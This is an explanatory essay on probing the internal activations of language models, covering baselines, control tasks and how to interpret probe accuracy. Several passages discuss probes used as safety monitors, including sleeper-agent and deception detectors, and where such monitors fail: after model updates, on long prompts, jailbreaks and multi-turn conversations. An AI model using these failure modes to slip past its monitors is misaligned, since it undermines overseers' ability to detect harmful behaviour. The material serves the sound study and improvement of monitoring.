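# Testing whether learned representations carry more than simple statistics, and whether the gain holds for new entities

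## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a trained neural network holds about its inputs. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, saves the numbers it computes internally for each one, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. The network stays fixed. A high score on inputs the probe wasn't trained on is usually taken to mean that the network represents the property, which is sometimes right, but there are several less interesting explanations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

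*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's popularity to a series of papers from 2015 to 2018 that tried to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's internal numbers. Researchers then used probing as a diagnostic. Nobody had explicitly taught these networks grammar, and a probe was an easy way to see how much of it they had picked up. Doubts followed quickly, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviewed the method's promises, its shortcomings and the attempts to fix them.

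Researchers have since cited probe results as evidence that a network trained only on text builds a "world model", an internal picture of what the text is about. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names through Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fitted probes for latitude and longitude, or for a date. Other probes serve as safety monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed monitors now running in Google's Gemini. Such monitors take very little extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers they use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that adds roughly 1% to computation, in which a probe screens all traffic to the Claude models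 and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) lists truthfulness, deception and hidden "sleeper-agent" behaviour among the properties that probes have detected, and adds that researchers usually evaluate a monitor on the model they built it for.

### From an input to a score

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind mainstream language models, each layer adds two terms to the vector of every token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

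$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t).$$

The attention term brings in information from the token and those before it, and the MLP term, a small network, transforms the result. The numbers in $h_t^l$ are the activations at that layer. Because attention has mixed in the earlier tokens, the last token's vector can carry information about the whole text, and many studies use it as the representation of the input. Others average the vectors of all tokens. A representation in this technical sense is a vector, and a probing study has to test whether it represents anything in the ordinary sense.

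A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. The researcher fits the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. For a numerical target $g$ changes nothing; for a choice among classes it turns the scores into probabilities. This looks too simple to go wrong. But a representation often has several thousand dimensions, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions a linear probe can generally fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

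$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates, and a larger $\lambda$ penalises large weights more heavily.

The penalty constrains the probe, but only testing on new data can show whether it has learned anything general. When data are limited, cross-validation lets the researcher use every example for both training and testing. For example, the researcher might divide 1,000 sentences into ten parts of 100, train a probe on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat with a new probe until each part has been the test set once. The reported score is the average of the ten test scores.

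What to average depends on the target. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, misleads when one class is rare: if 95 prompts in 100 are harmless, a probe that calls everything harmless is 95% accurate. AUC avoids this. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful prompt comes out higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. For numerical targets the usual measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

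$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{total squared error of the probe}}{\text{total squared error of always guessing the average}}.$$

If the true latitudes are 10, 20 and 30 and a probe predicts 12, 20 and 28, its R² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. If it predicts 30, 20 and 10, its R² is −3, far worse than the 0 it would get by guessing the average latitude every time.

AUC can also miss failures because it does not depend on where a monitor's alarm threshold is set. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that stay the same while the developer updates the underlying model. Checking the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold caught most of the damaging updates, while checking ranking missed most of them.

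### Four rival explanations of a high score

If a probe scores well on data it has not seen, something in the representation correlates with the label, but it may not be the property of interest. The probe may be relying on a confound, a feature that accompanies the label in the data and lets the probe succeed without that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from. Position does not fully explain the probes' accuracy, however, because among states from the same position, all 50 probes at the main layers still beat control probes trained on shuffled labels. The average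 AUC advantage was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

One rival explanation is that the probe has learned the task itself. Given enough capacity and labelled examples, it can acquire a skill that the network never had. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from it. For example, the vector for "dog" identifies the word, and the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. To address this, researchers can keep the probe simple and train it again on a control task, whose arbitrary labels the network cannot have encoded. When Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part of speech, one popular type of probe still scored 92.8%, compared with 97.3% on the real parts of speech.

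A simple probe can succeed just because simple statistics of the input, such as its length or which words occur in it, are enough for the task. Wang and colleagues studied probes that separate malicious from benign prompts, and these were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. The researchers then trained a simple naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it makes their 98% accuracy poor evidence for anything deeper, because word counts are nearly as accurate without any network.

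Results on new datasets strengthen the suspicion. The accuracy of a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Every HarmBench prompt is malicious, so this figure depends entirely on the threshold, and the probe may still rank malicious prompts above harmless ones better than 0.5% suggests. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines probes across 40 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. At two of the three sentence regions studied, the probes' accuracy correlated with how similar the datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary. Testing whether simple statistics explain a probe's accuracy requires either a baseline that uses only those statistics, with the same training and test data as the probe, or test cases matched so that the statistics cannot distinguish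 them.

Neither precaution is enough if the probe can recognise entities from its training data. A record is one row of data, such as an essay or a recording segment. An entity is something several records share, such as a speaker, a place or a whole dataset. If one speaker's recordings are in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by identifying the speaker and predicting the label it learned for them.

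A probe can score well by recognizing where a record came from, without detecting the property it is meant to predict. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict the proficiency of language learners from 6,049 essays in nine corpora, each with its own mix of levels. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 belonged to just two adjacent levels, so a probe that recognized Italian could narrow most of them to those two levels without detecting proficiency at all. On a random split, the probes averaged 0.587 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers withheld an entire corpus from training and tested on it, the average was 0.379. Testing only on entities that have no records in the training data, as they did here, exposes a probe's reliance on recognition. Some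 of the drop may have other causes, however, since a new corpus also brings different topics, tasks and raters.

The last rival explanation is that the result may be the best of many tries, regardless of what the representation contains. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that apparently responded to the emotions in them. They had run many tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones so that it kept nothing it had learned. The experiment correlated the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with the main directions of variation at every layer, and some of the correlations passed the conventional 5% significance test.

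If no real effect exists, a hundred independent tests at the 5% level yield five false findings on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Probing is prone to this problem because researchers can vary so many things. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted 345 probes in their first experiment alone, across models, layers and types of probe. Their best results were about 0.73, while the average was 0.587. Some of that difference must reflect better layers and better models, and some may be luck. Trying many probes is not a fault in itself. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points and kept the better ones, but no prompt appeared in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. Researchers can guard against false findings by scoring the best probe on data that was not used to choose it, and by correcting significance tests for the number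 of attempts.

### Decoding, adding and using

Even after all four rival explanations are ruled out, "the network represents the property" can mean three things, and papers often shift between them. It can mean that a probe can decode the property from the representation, that the representation adds information beyond a stated baseline, or that the network uses the information to produce its output. The tests in the following sections address the first two claims, but testing the third requires intervening on the network.

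Decoding is the weakest claim, and the easiest to establish. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of the properly trained BERT beat random guessing at sentiment by a wide margin. So sentiment was decodable. Yet no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which suggests that much of the score came from the words going in and owed little to anything the network had learned. (The later layers did pull ahead of the random copies somewhat, and an experiment with more than 1,000 sentences might have separated them.)

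The second claim is always relative to a baseline. A network computes everything from its input, so it cannot create information about that input, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple probe finds what it could not have found from the baseline's features. The gain, which is the probe's score minus the baseline's, measures this. The proficiency probes gained 0.141 on the random split and 0.043 on withheld corpora over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length. These gains do not show that the probes would have beaten a baseline that also counted words.

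A probe may decode information that the model does not use. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical paper, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to it, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Successful decoding is direct evidence for only the first condition. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets whether its owner navigates by it or uses it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing factory, which no traveller needs.

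To test for use, a researcher changes the representation and watches the output. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do it. Amnesic probing removes whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$, replacing $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Activation patching copies the component that the probe identified from one input's run into another's, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Both have weaknesses. A removal may take other information with it, and if behaviour does not change, the network may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. For Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinates, *More than Correlation* (2023) took up the causal question within months.

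In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Across the whole benchmark, the probes' accuracy did not significantly predict the models' accuracy. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to, showed a significant relation, and even there a probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax could produce a similar correlation. Because the study compared models without intervening on any of them, it cannot show that a given model ignores the structure a probe finds in it. But the results are evidence against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of a model's grammatical competence.

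How much the third claim matters depends on the purpose. A monitor can detect something using information the network never uses. Barez and colleagues cite a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. It reached an AUC above 0.99 although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Detection did not require knowing whether the model relied on the direction the probe had found. A monitor does need to stay accurate on traffic unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. A new probe design handled long prompts but did not fully handle jailbreaks or conversations of several turns.

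## Choosing baselines built from simple statistics

A probe's gain depends as much on the baseline as on the probe, and a weak baseline can make almost any representation look impressive. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on 22 language models to grade how strongly the evidence supports a medical claim. The probes had a median AUC of 0.718, below the 0.789 of a classifier that counted words and fragments of words. Adding activations to the word counts improved on word counts alone for none of the 22 models. However, the probes scored 0.113 higher in AUC than a classifier that used a claim's length, its density of hedging words and how common its words were. That comparison alone would suggest that the models represent evidence strength beyond wording.

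Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting several baselines, ranging from one that ignores the input to ones that capture much of its meaning. The baseline at which the gain disappears is a clue to what information the probe was using.

### Label frequencies, lengths and positions

The lowest baseline always predicts the most common label, or the average if the target is a number. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a probe can predict from a model's activations just before it answers whether it will refuse or give a wrong answer. One model produced 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals, so always predicting "wrong answer" is 73.2% accurate. A probe has to beat that figure, not 50%, to show that its input helps. Beating it rules out class imbalance as the explanation, but few other explanations.

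A baseline that uses a few numbers, such as length or position, tests whether the probe has learned the form of the input. Which numbers to include depends on how the data were produced. In Kazei's dataset, nearly every question about events after the model's training cutoff names a year, so the baselines include that cue. For whole conversations, a baseline discussed later uses seven numbers.

Answer length alone can rival much more elaborate methods. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false answers) on three question-answering datasets. On Mistral 7B, the average length of several sampled answers detected hallucinations with a mean AUC of 0.713. EigenScore, which measures how consistent a model's internal states are across sampled answers, reached 0.694, and the best method reached 0.732. EigenScore's correlation with answer length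 was 0.894 on Mistral and 0.826 on Llama 3.1 8B.

These detectors need no labelled examples, so they are not probes, and the result doesn't show that length explains any probe's accuracy. The comparison also slightly favours length, because the study tried three length statistics, and the one that did best on Llama, the spread of lengths, did worst on Mistral. Even so, a study of hallucination probes without a length baseline leaves an obvious explanation for their accuracy untested.

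Some researchers test whether length differs between classes instead of fitting a baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes to recognise the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions from simple recall to creating something new. They found no significant difference in question length between levels (p = 0.053) and concluded that length was unlikely to drive the probes' performance. But the p-value is barely above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a non-significant result is not evidence that the lengths are the same. Training a classifier on length alone would have directly measured how accurately length predicts the level.

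### Word counts

A probe that easily beats length may still depend on vocabulary. The standard test is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the value for word $w$ in text $d$ is

$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d) = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. Among 1,000 questions, a word that occurs in ten of them gets log 100, about 4.6, each time it appears. A word that occurs in all of them gets 0. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word.

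Adding counts of adjacent word pairs captures a little word order, and adding counts of short character sequences captures word endings, spelling and punctuation. TF-IDF can't capture how distant words relate to each other, or anything about words missing from the training data.

The gap between a TF-IDF baseline and a probe varies greatly with the property being detected. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that detect sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), where slurs and stock phrases are strong clues. On sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for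 a detector that used activations.

The paper's explanation is that sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". That is probably right in general, but "not bad" is a poor example because this baseline counted word pairs and could have learned the phrase from enough examples. Sarcasm, or a negation several words away, would be harder for it.

A probe can also beat a text-only baseline on average without beating it on every class. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that identify the type of step in a model's written reasoning. Overall, they beat the best text-only classifier for all three models tested. But the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that split a problem into parts, which tend to contain stock phrases.

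### Word vectors, sentence embeddings and the network's own inputs

To a word-count classifier, "doctor" and "physician" are as different as "doctor" and "carburettor". Static word embeddings fix this by giving words that occur in similar company similar vectors. The baseline averages the vectors of the words in a text:

$$\bar{e}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i).$$

A classifier trained on averaged word vectors from texts about Lyon can make a reasonable guess about Marseille, even if Marseille never appeared in its labelled data. Comparing a probe with this baseline tests whether the probe's success comes from information that word co-occurrence already supplies, which is a serious possibility for the claims about places and dates that a later section re-examines. The average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. A probe that beats the baseline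 may therefore have benefited from word order or context in a way that has little to do with the property of interest.

Sentence embeddings can capture order and context too. They come from a separate neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and that network may well represent the property itself. A gain over word counts suggests that the network under study makes the property easier to decode than vocabulary does, while a gain over sentence embeddings suggests that it does better than another trained network, possibly just because it is larger or learned from more text. Researchers should therefore report this comparison separately. They shouldn't treat a tie as proof that the probe relied on something superficial, because both networks may represent the property.

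A sentence embedding is not always a stronger baseline than TF-IDF. In Raimondi and Gabbrielli's study, the embedding assigned 62% of questions to the correct level, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, about 90% for the probes and 16.7% for chance. The probes' 17-point gain over TF-IDF is substantial, but it doesn't show what they detected. The 1,128 questions came from two datasets, one of computer-science students' queries and one of educational multiple-choice questions. If some levels came mostly from one dataset, recognising the source would have helped. The probes also tended to confuse "Apply" with "Create", two levels that are not adjacent. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that this happened because questions at both levels often use the imperative, which would mean the probes were still sensitive to phrasing.

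The last baseline uses the network's own input embeddings, the token vectors that go into the first layer. Their average over the text comes from the same tokens and has the same number of dimensions as the representation, so a gain over it suggests that the layers added something useful. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports results for classifying text by emotion, where chance was 10.0%. A probe on the input embeddings scored 54.5%, TF-IDF scored 54.6%, and the best probe, at layer 11, scored 63.6%. Word counts were therefore enough to get 44.6 of the layer-11 probe's 53.6 points above chance.

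Averaging the input embeddings across tokens matters because many probes use only the last token's activations, and that token's input embedding carries no information about the rest of the text. If every prompt ends with the same marker, this embedding is identical for all of them and the baseline cannot beat chance. An early layer is not a substitute for the input embeddings. The first layer in Raimondi and Gabbrielli's study, for example, is the output of the first transformer block, where attention has already brought in information from other tokens.

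### What makes the comparison fair

The probe and the baseline need the same training records, test records and metric. A difference in the amount of training data alone can produce a gain. In the emotion study, going from 80 to 320 training examples per emotion raised the probe's accuracy from 58.7% to 63.6%, an increase equal to more than half of its gain over TF-IDF. Word-count baselines can also need a lot of data, because a rare word has to appear in the training records before the classifier can learn a weight for it. On toxicity, the TF-IDF baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reached 0.904 with all of its roughly 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500.

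The baseline and the representation need equally careful tuning as well as equal data. Tayebi Arasteh used the same fixed penalty on large weights for every probe, whatever the length of the model's activation vectors. Adding activations to the word-based score lowered AUC by 0.056 on average, even though a well-tuned classifier could give the activations little weight and do about as well as the words alone. The loss was only 0.020 for the smallest model, whose vectors are shorter. This pattern suggests overfitting, and tuning the penalty might have narrowed the gap between probes and word counts. The finding that activations add nothing is therefore less certain. The lack of tuning probably hurt the representation here, whereas an untuned baseline would inflate the gain.

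Unequal numbers of features can also distort the comparison. A baseline may have three features, while the representation has 4,096 and TF-IDF has 10,000. With more features, a classifier can find more signal but can also fit more noise. Kazei projected the activations onto the 16 directions in which the training data vary most, and also tried other numbers of directions from 4 to 64. This limits overfitting but can discard a useful direction and so understate the gain. The alternative is to keep all the features and tune the regularization penalty separately for the probe and each baseline.

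Researchers should also choose the layer and the baseline on validation data, then score both on the test set. Kazei subtracted the best of four baselines from the best of 29 layers, using the same cross-validation scores to choose and to report. Because there were many more layers than baselines to choose from, the expected gain is slightly above zero even if the activations add nothing, and Kazei warns that margins within a couple of points carry this bias. For predicting whether Qwen3 1.7B would answer correctly, the gain was 2.4 points over all questions and −2.5 points on obscure ones, so there is no good evidence that the activations helped. For telling refusals from wrong answers, the gain was 7.4 points on that model and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, which is too large for the choice of layer to explain.

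A baseline can also be too strong. One of Kazei's four baselines included a category that reflected how hard the annotator expected each question to be, which is a human judgement rather than a simple statistic of the text. A gain over this baseline is still useful to know about, but it shows only that the activations distinguish questions within the same difficulty category. When the task was to predict whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff, the category revealed the label, so Kazei left it out.

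### What a new method adds to a toolkit

A strong baseline can overturn a result, as happened with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a network's activations as thousands of features, few of which are active at once, and many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts. A probe that uses only a handful of them might need less data and be less affected by noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from detecting spam to identifying front-page headlines. It compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on raw activations, not with simple statistics, but the same design works for either.

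The researchers called the design a "quiver of arrows". The arrows are the methods a practitioner already has, in this case logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each got ten settings to choose from. For every dataset, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on the test set. They then added SAE probes to the quiver and repeated the procedure. If $P$ is the original set of methods, the value of the addition is

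$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(P \cup \{\text{SAE}\}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(P),$$

where each term is the test score of whichever method did best on validation data. This number can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with both would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02. A new method is useful only if it is sometimes better and the validation data show when.

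With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions that ought to favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on inputs unlike the training data. SAE probes had no average advantage in any of these conditions. For flipped labels and unfamiliar inputs, validation performance does not reliably predict test performance, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text.

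Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, had originally reached a more favourable conclusion. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they reported that SAE probes beat the alternatives in 27% of comparisons across more than 60 datasets, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but later added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". A win rate of 27% is compatible with both conclusions because it doesn't measure the size of the losses, which they said were largest when data were scarce, or show whether anyone could have predicted the wins.

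The paper also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. At first, both kinds of probe used only the last token, and SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when the researchers gave them each feature's highest value across all tokens, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to weight, and used validation data to choose between the versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from using the whole text.

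SAE features did reveal confounds. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the ChatGPT text ended with a full stop more often, so a single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. Another feature tracked text length and separated news topics with an AUC of about 0.99 in three datasets. Logistic regression could also reveal the punctuation problem, since the probe responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. A baseline given only the text's length and last character might have exposed both problems.

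One reasonable objection is that the main experiments used layer 20 for every task because ordinary probes performed best there. A concept might have a clean SAE feature at some other layer. An ordinary probe can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak signals, but a probe restricted to a few features has fewer to combine. A fairer comparison would include every method at several layers. However, the researchers acknowledge that they used test scores to narrow down the choice of SAEs, which should have helped the SAE probes. They also note that even perfect features might give only a mild advantage in probing, so the result is weak evidence about how useful SAEs are for other purposes, such as discovering concepts nobody has labelled.

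### A gain that grew when the wording was misleading

Activations sometimes beat every text baseline by a wide margin. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes to predict whether a user's query to an AI system needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by booking a flight. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reply. The baselines were two TF-IDF classifiers and E5, a sentence-embedding model from 2022, all trained on the same 1,600 queries as the probes.

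The researchers then wrote 220 test queries with the help of AI models, each worded to suggest the wrong answer about one of the three requirements. For example, one query mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the user needs live inventory data, but the query already contains the number the user wants. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Predictor | Ordinary queries, all three correct | Misleading queries, all three correct | Misleading queries, targeted requirement correct |
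|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% | 61.8% |
| TF-IDF with character runs added | 86.0% | 35.9% | 62.3% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.1% |

The misleading wording clearly led the word-count baselines to wrong answers. When it targeted the need for processing, both were right 44.3% of the time, worse than chance, while the probe was right 67.1% of the time. The probe's lead over the best baseline in getting all three requirements right grew from 8.0 points on ordinary queries to 21.8 on misleading ones. This wider lead is hard to explain if the probe relied only on the same cues as the baselines. Those cues also affected the probe, however, since its own accuracy fell by more than 33 points. Probes on three other models did about as well, getting all three requirements right on 58.2% to 62.3% of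 misleading queries.

The researchers designed these queries to defeat methods that depend on wording, so the larger gain doesn't estimate what activations add on everyday queries. A newer or larger sentence-embedding model might also come closer to the probe's accuracy than E5 did. Choo and colleagues used a query's literal verbs to decide whether it would change something in the world, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user plainly wants to book one. The probe's 97.3% accuracy on queries that targeted this requirement, compared with 79.5% for the best baseline, is therefore good evidence that it recognised explicit commands, but not that it detected what the user ultimately wanted.

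## Checking that the probe has not simply learned the task

Even when a probe beats every text baseline, it may be unclear whether the network learned the property or the probe did. Researchers often train part-of-speech probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. Its training portion has about 950,000 labelled words, enough for a flexible classifier to learn a lot of grammar from scratch. The control task mentioned earlier measures how much a probe can learn from labels the network cannot have learned.

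### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang began with a list of every distinct word in the corpus. For each word they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, so that "run" might become an adjective. Every occurrence of "run" then got that tag, whatever the sentence. They trained the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and subtracted:

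$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

To succeed on the control task, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data. Control accuracy therefore measures how well this probe can memorise labels word by word from this representation.

The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that runs two layers of a recurrent network over context-free word vectors. A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barks" in "the dog barks". For the control version of this task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The results below are for ELMo's first layer. The probes' hidden layers had 1,000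 units each. The bilinear probe scores pairs of words with a single matrix of weights.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

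On parts of speech, the hidden layer added 0.1 points of real accuracy and 21.6 points of memorising ability, so the linear probe's score is much better evidence about ELMo. The choice is harder for dependencies, where a hidden layer added 3.3 points of real accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a high score by memorising, but not that it did.

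Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Several studies had found that probes identify parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, so it may be easier for a probe to identify the word from it, and the word alone is enough to predict most tags. Dependency probes with one hidden layer showed the same reversal, with higher accuracy on the first layer (92.5% against 89.5%) and higher selectivity on the second (1.4 against −1.0). The paper describes the second layer as more selective for every probe, but its figures include an exception, the bilinear probe, which had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

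This doesn't prove that the second layer represents grammar better, because a layer's selectivity can rise just because it encodes less information about word identity. The paper's accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, concedes that the result "merely reopens the question".

### What other controls isolate

Shuffling the training labels is a simpler control, and a weaker one. In a control task the random label stays with the word, so a probe that memorises it in training is right again at test time. After a shuffle the label stays with nothing, and the probe should score at chance on new data however much it memorised. If it scores higher, something in the procedure is inflating the results, such as choosing the best layer on the test set. (Many repeated shuffles also yield a p-value, which a later section covers.)

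Shuffled labels can also serve as a control for interventions. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes for factors such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They then pushed the model's activations along each probe's direction to see whether its judgement of blame changed. As controls, they pushed equally hard along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Without these controls, a change in judgement might only show that the model is sensitive to any push of that size.

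Random projections control for the number of dimensions. *No Training Required* (2019) describes a version that multiplies each word vector $e_i$ by a matrix $W$ of random numbers and pools the results over the sentence, for example by averaging:

$$h = f_{\text{pool}}(W e_i).$$

The output can be as long as the representation under study, although only the word vectors it is built from were trained. Length alone can greatly affect a probe's results. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) joined each of ELMo's context-free word vectors to a copy of itself, which made the vectors longer without adding information. On a test of labelling grammatical relations, the doubled vectors beat ELMo's first layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples, whereas the original vectors never beat it. By the end of training, the first layer scored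 85.7% and the doubled vectors 72.9%.

An untrained network with the same architecture also mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, but with random weights. A gain over this baseline is evidence that training contributed something, though the gain can be very small. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that the best trained models beat untrained ones by only a few percentage points when the probes had all the available labels, and suggests this is because the probes memorised configurations of words and their tags. Hewitt and Liang note that the trained models clearly outperformed the untrained ones when the probes had less data.

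In their own experiment, a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on parts of speech from an untrained network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo, so the probe on ELMo had less access to word identity and presumably relied more on something the network had learned. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so the comparison isolates only the effect of training the layers above them. An untrained GPT-2 serves as the same kind of baseline in a later section, which re-examines predictions of brain activity.

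Researchers can also limit the probe itself. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2% but lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but here it slightly lowered selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1. Strong penalties on large weights worked, but only at certain settings, which researchers have to find by trial and error.

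### Counting the effort as well as the result

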